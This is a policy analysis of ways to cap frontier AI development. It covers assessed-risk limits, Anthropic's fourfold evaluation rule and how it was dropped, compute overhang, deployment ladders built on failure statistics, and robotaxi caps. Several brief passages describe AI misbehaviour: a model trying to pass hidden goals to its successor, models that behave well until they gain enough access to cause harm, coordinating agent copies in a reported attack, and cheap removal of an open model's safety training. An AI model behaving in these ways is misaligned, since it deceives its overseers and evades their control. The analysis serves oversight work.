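In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. For example, it suggests requiring each company to create less than 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or of people permanently losing control of their future. Several outside assessors with the same access to the company as its employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, taking into account what the company planned to train and how it would respond if something went wrong. The government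 would combine their estimates into a weighted average, using the same weights for every company.

A cap tied to safety evaluations would slow a company only when slowing down or changing its methods would make development safer. If the company caught a model trying to pass its hidden goals on to its successor, the assessors could insist that the company withdraw the model, whereas a compute floor would let it keep running. A company could also earn permission to move faster by choosing a safer design that needed ten times as much compute.

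Lifland and colleagues derive the 1% figure from the total takeover risk of about 40% that they think such a regime could achieve. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

If the rule stretched the same period to 30 months and every company stayed at the limit, the combined risk would be about 60%, so the monthly limit would have to fall as the period grew longer. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even 1% is enormously high by ordinary standards. America's aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour.

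They still think companies might struggle to stay within the risk limit, and they have serious doubts about the assessors. The assessors would have to accurately estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. METR already assesses AI companies with their consent, but its report gives no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures. A hostile government could use the process to punish a company, which would find it hard to prove that a judgement was biased. Records can settle whether a company has spent 12% of its compute on capability research under a 5% limit, but not whether its monthly risk is 0.8% or 1.2%.

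A monthly risk limit would also give companies a strong reason to reduce next month's risk, but perhaps little reason to fund safety research that takes years. Lifland and colleagues add that the assessments might leave out the danger of a rival stealing or copying the model.

### Which limits would rise after an evaluation

None of these limits would rise simply because a developer had completed a safety evaluation. Miotti's danger threshold comes closest, since a developer can exceed it with good enough evidence. But each model must pass its own evaluation, and none can ever exceed 10^24 FLOP. That upper limit would change mainly to keep up with better training methods.

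Scher and colleagues set much broader conditions for lifting their limits. Examples include a long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. No single developer's test results could raise the limit. Keep the Future Human calls its limits "adjustable as appropriate" and gives no condition for raising them. Under its proposal, a developer with a convincing safety case could get a licence or lighter legal liability, but not a higher limit.

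The AI Futures Project's halt would end when the government had something better ready. Its floors could rise or fall with measured capability, so an evaluation might tighten them. Under the nine-month lag, each model becomes available for research on its due date, whether or not anyone has tested it.

A regulator could add a release condition to most of these rules, so that completing a set of evaluations raises the research share from 5% to 10%, for instance, or shortens the lag from nine months to six. It would make little sense to do this with the risk limit, allowing a company 2% risk a month instead of 1% because it had finished its tests. Good results should instead lower the assessors' estimate of its risk, which would give the company more room under the same limit.

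### The trade-off between counting and judging

The quantities that are easiest to count are poor guides to danger because danger can grow while they stay the same. Better methods can produce more dangerous models with the same training compute, and a company can stay at its permitted research share while its models become harder to control. Assessed risk would reflect both changes, but only if the assessors noticed them and resisted pressure to ignore them.

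The choice of limit also determines who bears the uncertainty. In Gan's model, limits on compute shares make the dates of progress predictable but leave the risk uncertain, while a risk ceiling, if it works, keeps the monthly risk down but leaves the delay uncertain. In the main scenario, the ceiling delays the lab by 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and by 25 months if it is half as productive.

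Customers lose out when better models arrive later. IFP warns that slowing the frontier could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases, and would favour measures that keep existing AI spreading as fast as possible. The compute floors address this concern fairly well because they give customers more capacity in return for slower improvement.

Tying a cap to evaluations makes a crude measure more acceptable, because evaluators look for danger before the limit rises. The cap then only has to prevent a large increase in danger between evaluations. A cap on training compute alone can't reliably do this, since a company could use its existing models to discover better methods. Adding a limit on research compute, or on the models that do the research, would partly address this but require more intrusive auditing. Assessed risk seems better suited to deciding when to raise the cap than to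 defining it. Compliance could then be determined from records, and assessors would only have to judge whether to raise the limit.

| Quantity limited | Closeness to danger | Ease of measurement | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per model | Low: better methods weaken the link every year | High: inspectors can check chips and running time | Medium: current models stay, but larger ones arrive later |
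| Share of compute for capability research | Low to medium: slows research whether or not it is dangerous | Medium: auditors must sort mixed uses | Low to medium: more capacity now, slower improvement |
| Age of models used for AI research | Medium: acts on self-improvement, but ignores other dangers | Medium: age is clear, but "AI research" is not | Low to medium: customers can use new models before researchers do |
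| Measured capability index | Medium: includes better methods, but can hide a dangerous skill | Medium: possible only once a model exists | Medium to high: depends on whether the limit blocks research or release |
| Assessed risk | High, if the assessors are right | Low: depends on contested judgements | Uncertain: small if safety is easy, years of delay if it is hard |

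## Setting how far a developer may scale between evaluations

A scaling step is small enough if a model scaled to its limit cannot be much more dangerous than the last model evaluators tested. Smaller steps make this more likely, but each one requires another round of testing. Anthropic made the main attempt to quantify the limit, setting it in 2023 at a fourfold increase in effective compute. The company wrote the rule for itself and could change it with its board's approval, which it did several times.

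### Anthropic's fourfold rule

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at the second level. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have stronger security in place before training such a model, and to pause training if that security was not in place.

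To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice when a model was approaching the third level. It committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can add abilities without a larger run. Anthropic estimated effective compute mainly from how well a model predicted text it had not seen, which perplexity also measures.

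The policy included a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become truly dangerous. In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids triggering the tests and is then scaled up fourfold in effective compute before the next round, which leaves a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Anthropic intended this remainder to let training continue safely during the tests.

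The fourfold mark was a deadline for testing, as in METR's scheme, and Anthropic could train past it without waiting for results.

The margin between fourfold and sixfold makes a large difference within a single training run, where compute adds up at a steady rate. Take a 90-day run that will finish at 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested, with no change in methods. It passes the fourfold mark on about day 22 and the sixfold mark on about day 34, so testers have 11 days to finish before the run reaches the sixfold limit. Under a fourfold cap, the run would have to stop on day 22 until testing was complete. Anthropic warned that serious evaluations could be very time-consuming, partly because testers would probably have to fine-tune the model first.

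The numbers four and six were judgements, and Anthropic expected to revise them. The company suggested that more dangerous models might need testing after every twofold increase.

### How long a step lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a developer uses up a step of size *s* in

12 × ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*g*) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute another factor of three. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a fourfold step lasts about 6.1 months. If the developer stopped for six weeks after each step and made no progress of any kind during the hold, each fourfold increase would take about 7.5 months, and growth would fall to about ninefold a year.

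At the same 15-fold rate, the remaining factor of 1.5 in Anthropic's margin would last about eight weeks. Effective compute would double every three months, so the quarterly tests would usually come well before it had grown fourfold.

Estimates of both inputs vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, has estimated that training compute grows four to five times a year. The contribution of better methods is harder to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is close to the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. AI models that do research could push the rate above that range. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case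 of this kind, and the first row shows a developer that adds no more chips.

| Growth in training compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to use up a fourfold step | Yearly growth with a six-week hold after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 3× | 15 months | 2.7× |
| 4× | 1.8× | 7× | 8.4 months | 5.5× |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 6.1 months | 9× |
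| 5× | 5.3× | 26× | 5.1 months | 13× |
| 5× | 20× | 100× | 3.6 months | 28× |

A hold of fixed length removes a larger share of growth when progress is fast. But even with a six-week hold after every step, the developer in the last row grows nearly twice as fast as the developer in the middle row would with no holds. A fourfold step rule with a short hold guarantees that tests happen more often as progress speeds up, but it does not keep the yearly pace close to constant.

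A calendar-based rule has the opposite weakness, because the gap between tested and untested models is widest when progress is fastest. Testing every six months allows 2.7-fold growth between tests in the second row and tenfold growth in the last.

### What happened to the interval

Anthropic kept its original rule for about a year. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It said the extra days had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months. In the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic explains that the three-month interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

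Three days make little difference, since growth of 15-fold a year adds only about 2% in that time. The longer interval matters more because, at that rate, it allows nearly fourfold growth between scheduled tests instead of twofold.

More troubling, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer, and that current techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, which it thought posed minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. The new version dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results. The fourfold step remained, but without a reliable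 margin nobody could tell how close to danger one more step would bring a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of better fine-tuning and other enhancements. It said testing and the decision that followed should ideally take no more than about a month. If a model fell just below a danger threshold, a footnote let the employee responsible for the policy limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. That limit would have been a true cap on scaling, but imposing it was left to one employee's discretion.

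Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, removed the fourfold trigger. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that it thinks pose significant additional risks. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model falls within the scope of the reports. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decides how large an increase calls for a new analysis.

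### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In the same version, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause whenever scaling got ahead of its safety measures. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has a clear lead with such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay as needed to match their protections. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases.

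Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve the security needed for later models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, the company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

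Respondents disagreed about whether the old pledge had been worth much. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, argue that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing. But they had already thought a pause unlikely. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since it would then have to add costly safeguards or stop. They would rather Anthropic admit its limits than retain a promise it wouldn't honour, though they note that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

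thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is less forgiving, and argues that people relied on the commitments and that breaking them makes future coordination harder. The article quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Habryka nonetheless thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should be held accountable for having promised it. In a separate exchange that the article also quotes, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop, and that the new commitments offer more transparency that outsiders can verify.

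Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because of competition, but it had dropped the sixfold margin 16 months earlier because it could not measure it. A law that bound every developer would remove much of the competitive pressure, but the regulator would still have to decide how far developers may scale between evaluations without knowing how far a model is from danger.

### Overhang

The ninefold figure above is based on the assumption that a developer makes no progress during a hold. In practice, its new chips keep arriving and its researchers keep finding better methods. These accumulate into an overhang that the developer can use as soon as the hold ends.

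If growth is 15-fold a year, six weeks of accumulated progress would allow an immediate increase of about 37% after a hold. The developer would then reach its next fourfold mark on the same date as if it had not paused, and its long-run growth would return to 15-fold a year. If chips kept arriving but researchers stopped improving methods during each hold, long-run growth would be about 12-fold a year. A two-week hold, like the one OpenAI placed on some of its training in 2026, would allow an immediate increase of only about 11%.

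A pause on training delays the next jump in effective compute and may well make it larger. If a developer's chips and methods kept improving during a one-year pause, its next model could have 15 times the effective compute of its last, with no tested model in between. After a two-year pause, the increase could be 225-fold.

A limit on step size applies however long the developer has waited. After the one-year pause, a fourfold limit would require the developer to train and evaluate a model at four times the old size before training one at 15 times. After two years, it would have to stop for evaluation at 4, 16 and 64 times the old size before reaching 225 times. The evaluators would always have a recent, somewhat weaker model to learn from. This helps if tests designed around one generation of models work reasonably well on the next, which is much more plausible for a fourfold increase than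 for a 225-fold one.

The steps could still come in quick succession. Three six-week holds total 18 weeks, so most of the 225-fold increase could happen within a year or two if the training runs were short. A regulator would also need to set a minimum time between steps to limit how fast a developer scales.

The limit also has to count improvements in training methods. If it applied only to FLOP, a developer could wait a year, raise its training compute fourfold and gain another factor of three from methods discovered in the meantime, for a 12-fold increase in total. A single discovery can use up the whole allowed increase. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Under a fourfold limit on effective compute, a developer adopting it would have had to train its next model with no more than 56% of the FLOP used for the last.

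Gan assumes that moving quickly between levels creates no extra danger. If that is right, a step limit does little more than force evaluations. The limit is more useful if large, sudden increases are themselves dangerous.

### One date for every developer

An online proposal, *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, combines a step limit with a fixed calendar. On 1 January, a regulator raises the maximum size of a training run for all companies. Any company that wants to use the new limit must already have registered a plan describing how it expects the model to behave and what would lead the company to halt the run. The regulator treats all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and takes six months to evaluate them. Outsiders, including rival companies, could also try to show that a model is unsafe. Models that pass can go on sale on 31 December. If none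 passes, the regulator delays the next increase until some do.

The shared dates are meant to discourage racing. A company that finishes training in February gets its approval no earlier than one that finishes in June, so it has less reason to cut corners. Companies would also know in advance when the limit should next rise, which may make them more willing to wait. But because the limit rises for all companies together, a company whose model failed in December could apparently begin a larger run in January if a competitor's model had passed.

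The proposal gives safety researchers a year with the approved models to develop new tests, and is meant to prevent larger runs until they have had time to do so. If the limit rises every January, however, companies can start training the next generation the day after the researchers' year begins. The researchers would then have about six months before the regulator needed their tests.

The proposal leaves open how large each increase should be, and suggests measuring size by FLOP or number of weights. A FLOP limit doesn't account for better methods, which also raise effective compute. If the limit rose fourfold each year and methods improved threefold, effective compute could grow 12-fold a year, not much slower than the 15-fold rate without a cap. To keep that growth to fourfold with the same improvement in methods, the regulator could raise the FLOP limit by only a third each year.

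A slow-rising limit would clash with another part of the plan, which lets anyone train models of the size permitted two or three generations earlier without oversight. Suppose the regulator raised the limit by a third each year and stopped overseeing models of the size permitted two years earlier. A company using the latest methods could then train an unsupervised model with 2.25 times the effective compute of the newest approved one. If the limit instead rose fourfold each year, the unsupervised model would have only three-quarters of the approved one's effective compute. In general, the two-year exemption is safe only if the FLOP limit rises faster than methods improve.

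A commenter on the proposal worries about this kind of sudden improvement in methods, because a company that discovered one could use it internally without submitting a model for approval. The author concedes that the plan does not directly regulate methods, and doubts that regulators could recognise an important advance, whereas they could measure compute. Another objection is that the regulator might never approve a model close to superintelligence, since any such model would be at least somewhat dangerous. The proposal requires the regulator to decide on schedule, but the regulator could do so by refusing approval.

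### Raising a reactor to full power

Nuclear engineers already use a step rule with tests at each level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it in Regulatory Guide 1.68, its guidance on testing new water-cooled power plants. After loading the fuel and starting a chain reaction, the operator tests the reactor at up to about 5% of full power, then raises the output in steps to roughly 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. At these levels, staff check things like how power is distributed across the core and how the plant responds when its turbine suddenly shuts down. They compare the results with criteria written beforehand, and designated reviewers must approve the results before the operator raises the power again.

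The plateaus are evenly spaced, but the increases get smaller in proportion. Going from 5% to 25% is a fivefold increase, while the later ones are twofold, 1.5-fold and 1.33-fold. The operator therefore moves more cautiously as output nears the level at which a fault could do the most damage. A constant fourfold step in AI scaling lacks this caution. Anthropic's early suggestion of twofold intervals for more dangerous models, and its later footnote about smaller steps near a threshold, would have added some.

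The operator can plan its steps this way because it knows the reactor's full power in advance. Engineers choose that figure when they design the plant, and they calculate what the instruments should show at each plateau. An unexpected reading at 50% reveals a mistake in the calculations before the reactor goes any higher. AI developers have no equivalent figure, because nobody knows how much effective compute would make a model dangerous, so they can't tell how close the current model is to that point. Anthropic needed roughly this information for its sixfold margin but could not obtain it.

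A reactor is also easier to pause than AI development. Its power stays at 50% while reviewers study the results, and the operator can quickly reduce it if a test goes badly. An AI developer's methods keep improving during a hold, and by the time a model is found to be dangerous, it already exists and can be stolen.

AI regulators could still borrow the practice of writing down predictions before each step. The registered plans in the Rolling Thresholds proposal would include such predictions, and Anthropic's 2023 policy called for internal forecasts of a model's capabilities before each training run. A regulator could base the size of the next step on the forecast's accuracy. A developer that correctly predicted its new model's test results might get another fourfold step, while one whose model did far better than expected on a dangerous task might get only a twofold step, even if the model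 was below the danger threshold.

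## Limiting how many systems are deployed

A model that passes its evaluations can still fail in use, and the number of failures grows with the amount of work it does. A deployment cap limits that amount. Limited deployment also produces evidence that evaluators cannot get before release, because customers ask for things that testers never thought of. If the evidence reveals problems, a regulator can lower the cap, as long as the model runs only on computers that the developer controls.

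### Choosing a unit

AI systems are harder for a regulator to count than cars leaving a factory because "one AI system" has no obvious meaning. When a company offers a model to customers, each server loads the weights into memory once and uses them for many conversations at the same time. If a server handles 64 conversations, an inspector could count one system or 64.

Agents make deployed systems harder to count. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, and it can start other agents to help and shut them down seconds later. If customers start 1.2 million agents in a day and each runs for 30 seconds, an average of about 417 are running at any moment. A cap of 1,000 running copies would permit all this work if customers spread it evenly over the day, but would block some of it if they started all the agents at nine in the morning.

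The number of users is easier to define if everyone needs an account, but one user might ask for a recipe while another runs thousands of agents. Counting customers has the same problem, since one customer may build the model into a product used by millions. These counts are still useful when the main worry is who can gain access to a dangerous skill. For example, a regulator concerned about cyberattacks might care more about how many people can attempt one than about how much computing they use.

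Agent-hours measure how long agents spend working. The 1.2 million short-lived agents would use 10,000 agent-hours a day, however they were spread out. But an agent on faster chips does more work in an hour.

A cap on inference compute avoids the problem of counting systems. For a standard network, reading or producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with one trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. A cap of 10^24 FLOP a day would allow about 500 billion tokens, whether a thousand agents or a million produced them. Inference compute is also an important source of capability, since a model can often do better by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds in European and American rules places any obligation on inference. In an example from the paper, a capability that requires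 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 FLOP of training in a model that uses much more inference.

A limit on inference compute loosens as methods improve, just like a limit on training compute. If a developer halves the compute needed for each task, its customers can do twice as many tasks under the same cap.

A regulator could also count tasks of a particular kind, such as changes to a bank's live software or orders for synthetic DNA. Tasks are the unit closest to the harm, and counting them lets evaluators calculate a failure rate. However, someone has to work out what each agent is doing, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Assuming the company running the model cooperates, Ansari finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of 20 methods for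 monitoring, verifying and controlling inference.

A sensible design would probably cap total inference compute and set much lower limits on a few dangerous kinds of task. Enforcing the overall cap would require little knowledge of what customers were doing, and closer monitoring could be limited to services that can perform the dangerous tasks.

### Counting a developer's own use

A cap that covered only deployment to customers would miss much of what a frontier developer does with its models. The lab whose accounts Gan studied spent most of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. Internal agents may also have more dangerous access than customers' agents, because they can work on the company's training code and on their successor models.

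A cap that counts only inference for customers could make matters worse, because a company that could not use its spare chips for customers would have a strong reason to use them for capability research. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customer compute would have the opposite effect. A deployment cap therefore has to count inference for employees and internal research in the same unit as inference for customers, and a government would probably also want to limit research compute.

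The law offers little help with this. Ansari, drawing on earlier legal work, reports that the EU's AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out how its obligations apply to inference inside a company.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a model performs *n* tasks without a serious failure. If every task has the same chance *p* of failing, and failures are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

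(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000. At 10 million tasks a day, the higher rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

The rule also means that a developer whose model only just met the regulator's standard would nearly always fail to prove it. To have a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure, a model needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 95,000, which is 28 times lower than the rate the developer could demonstrate with that clean record.

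### A ladder of tenfold releases

A regulator can use the 3/*n* bound to decide how quickly deployment may grow. Suppose it first permits 1,000 tasks a day and raises the limit tenfold after every 30 days without a serious failure.

| Tasks per day | Clean tasks after 30 days | Upper bound on failure rate | Most failures per day after the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
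| 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| 1 million | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The model reaches 10 million tasks a day after 120 days. At each increase, the regulator can rule out with 95% confidence a rate above about one failure a day at the next level. If it had gone straight from 1,000 tasks a day to 10 million after the first month, it could have ruled out only rates above 1,000 failures a day.

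The last column stays the same because the evidence grows as fast as the deployment. The bound depends on how long the model spends on each rung and how large the next increase is. After *T* days without a failure, the bound for an *s*-fold increase is 3*s* ÷ *T* failures a day.

Smaller steps can be quicker. If the regulator doubled the limit every six days, the bound would still be one failure a day, and the model would pass 10 million tasks a day after 14 steps, or 84 days. But reviewers would have to decide every six days, after less than a full week of ordinary use.

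The regulator also has to say what happens after a failure. One failure in *n* tasks gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so a developer with one failure would need about 48 days on a rung to match the evidence from 30 days without any. Sending the developer back to the bottom rung after any failure would be simpler, but would give it a strong reason not to report one.

One failure a day may be tolerable if the failure is a mishandled refund. To rule out more than one failure a year, the regulator would have to make each tenfold rung last 30 years. The ladder therefore suits failures that are fairly common and recoverable.

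### Where the ladder breaks down

The calculation treats failures as independent, but every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same flaws. Suppose an unusual condition makes all the copies fail together and has a 1% chance of arising on any given day. There is a 74% chance that it would not arise during a 30-day rung, however many tasks the model did each day. The regulator gets only one observation per day of a flaw like this, so after 30 days without a failure it can conclude only that the daily chance of a shared failure is below about 10%.

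Driverless cars have shown this kind of shared weakness. In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned developers of a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had not responded properly to flares, smoke or traffic cones. More miles on ordinary roads would do little to reveal this weakness.

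An update can introduce a new flaw into every copy of a model at once. The evidence from earlier deployment stages then applies to a model that is no longer in use. A regulator could require developers to repeat every stage after each update, but that would discourage small fixes, including safety fixes. If the regulator could distinguish major updates from minor ones, it could instead send major updates back to the first stage and minor ones back one stage.

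The 3/*n* bound assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, but an attacker looks for a request that makes the model fail and then repeats it. A model could complete 30 million ordinary tasks without trouble and still fail almost every time someone used the right trick. Wider deployment also gives attackers more reason to look for one.

If a developer publishes the model's weights, the cap stops working. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer can slow, monitor or withdraw a model it hosts, but can do none of this to a downloaded copy. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of compute. The original model's evaluation would provide little evidence about the altered version, and nobody could limit how many copies people ran.

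The most serious gap is that the four rungs in the table can miss rare catastrophes. Suppose that one task in a billion leads to a disaster. A model would perform about 33 million tasks on those rungs, so there is only a 3% chance that a disaster would happen there. Afterward, at 10 million tasks a day, one would happen every 100 days on average.

Engineers can learn about car crashes by studying near misses, but a model that behaved well until it had enough access to do serious damage might produce no near misses to study. Copies of a model can also do things together that none could do alone, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face. A small release may never have enough copies running to reveal this. For these dangers, a developer needs other evidence, such as a safety case arguing that the model could not cause a disaster even if it tried.

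### Federal limits on unusual vehicles

Robotaxis are the closest precedent for a deployment cap, since one company's vehicles share the same driving software. American governments have limited the number of robotaxis in several ways, but they have rarely raised a limit because of safety evidence.

A federal exemption allows a manufacturer to sell or operate up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet every safety standard. It lasts two years and can be renewed through a new application. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. A separate exemption for research and demonstrations is more restrictive. In one case, NHTSA exempted only the vehicles listed in its letter, prohibited paid rides and required separate permission for every additional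 vehicle.

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA gave the larger exemption to Zoox for a robotaxi with no manual controls. It excused the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, brakes and rear visibility. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceeded what a compliant car would need, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately" (Aletihad, 2026). NHTSA was therefore satisfied with the vehicle before it had finished learning about the automated driving system, and the cap limits how many people are exposed to that system in the meantime.

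The conditions on Zoox resemble those an AI regulator might want. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, advance notice of major software releases, and NHTSA's power to order every vehicle off the road if it finds an imminent danger. If the technology matures, NHTSA can let Zoox operate in more places or under looser terms. But it cannot raise the limit of 2,500 vehicles to reward a good record, because the limit is the same for every manufacturer that uses this exemption.

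The limit is also poorly suited to controlling software risk because it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption from the vehicle standards. The maker of a robotaxi that meets all the standards can build as many as it likes under this rule, however badly the software drives. An AI cap could have the same flaw if it covered models above a compute threshold but left out a smaller model with more dangerous tools.

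There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 of them would cover that distance in two years, the length of the exemption. But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, so regulators also have to rely on injuries and minor crashes, which are common enough to measure sooner.

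NHTSA has loosened its exemption rules twice without changing the limit. In June 2025, it promised to process applications faster. In July 2026, it allowed exemptions for vehicles that had already been built, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. That month, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" and to rely on mandatory safety management systems and data sharing, according to Mondaq.

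Congress has considered raising the limit from 2,500 to 90,000 through the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. This 36-fold increase would happen in one step, and the summary mentions no requirement to show good results at 2,500 first. The increase may since have been dropped, as the table of contents of a replacement text from May, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), lists no section on vehicle exemptions. Two days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48 to 1 to send an amended bill to the full House, according to its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026).

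### A local cap with no safety test

Washington, DC, has considered a cap on autonomous vehicles, but the condition for raising it had little to do with crashes. Under *B26 0684 Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, each operator could run 200 vehicles until 2028. It could then ask for more by submitting a plan for parking, reducing empty trips, serving all eight wards and helping disabled passengers request rides. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the bill did not specify whether approval would raise the limit for one company or for all.

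In its *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*, the think tank Institute for Progress asked for a cap of at least 600 vehicles and "transparent, outcome-based thresholds" for expansion. The revised bill of 9 November instead keeps the limit of 200 per operator, adds a citywide limit of 800, and removes the regulator's power to raise either, as Rogers (2026) explains in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*. Any increase would need a new law, even if the vehicles had a perfect record.

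The citywide limit fixes a weakness of per-company caps, which let the total grow whenever another company enters the market. An AI regulator would face the same choice. Limits on each developer are easier to enforce, but people exposed to the risk care about the total number of systems deployed.

The revised bill would also require each company to complete at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the city before applying to carry paying passengers. If a company finished those miles without a crash, the 3/*n* bound on its crash rate would be one per 25,000 miles. A full fleet of 200 vehicles, each driving 50,000 miles a year, could still have up to 400 crashes a year. The testing would reveal a very poor driving system, but it is far too short to justify deploying even the first 200 vehicles on statistical grounds alone.

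### Cruise in California

California did change a limit in response to safety evidence, but only by lowering it. On 10 August 2023, one state regulator allowed the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issued the permits for driverless operation, told Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless vehicles by day and 150 at night.

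This cap applied to the number of vehicles operating at the same time, whereas the federal exemption's cap applies to the number built in a year. It was to last until the department had finished its investigation and Cruise had made suitable corrections.

The limit never rose. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving the dragging out of its first account. Cruise disputed this.

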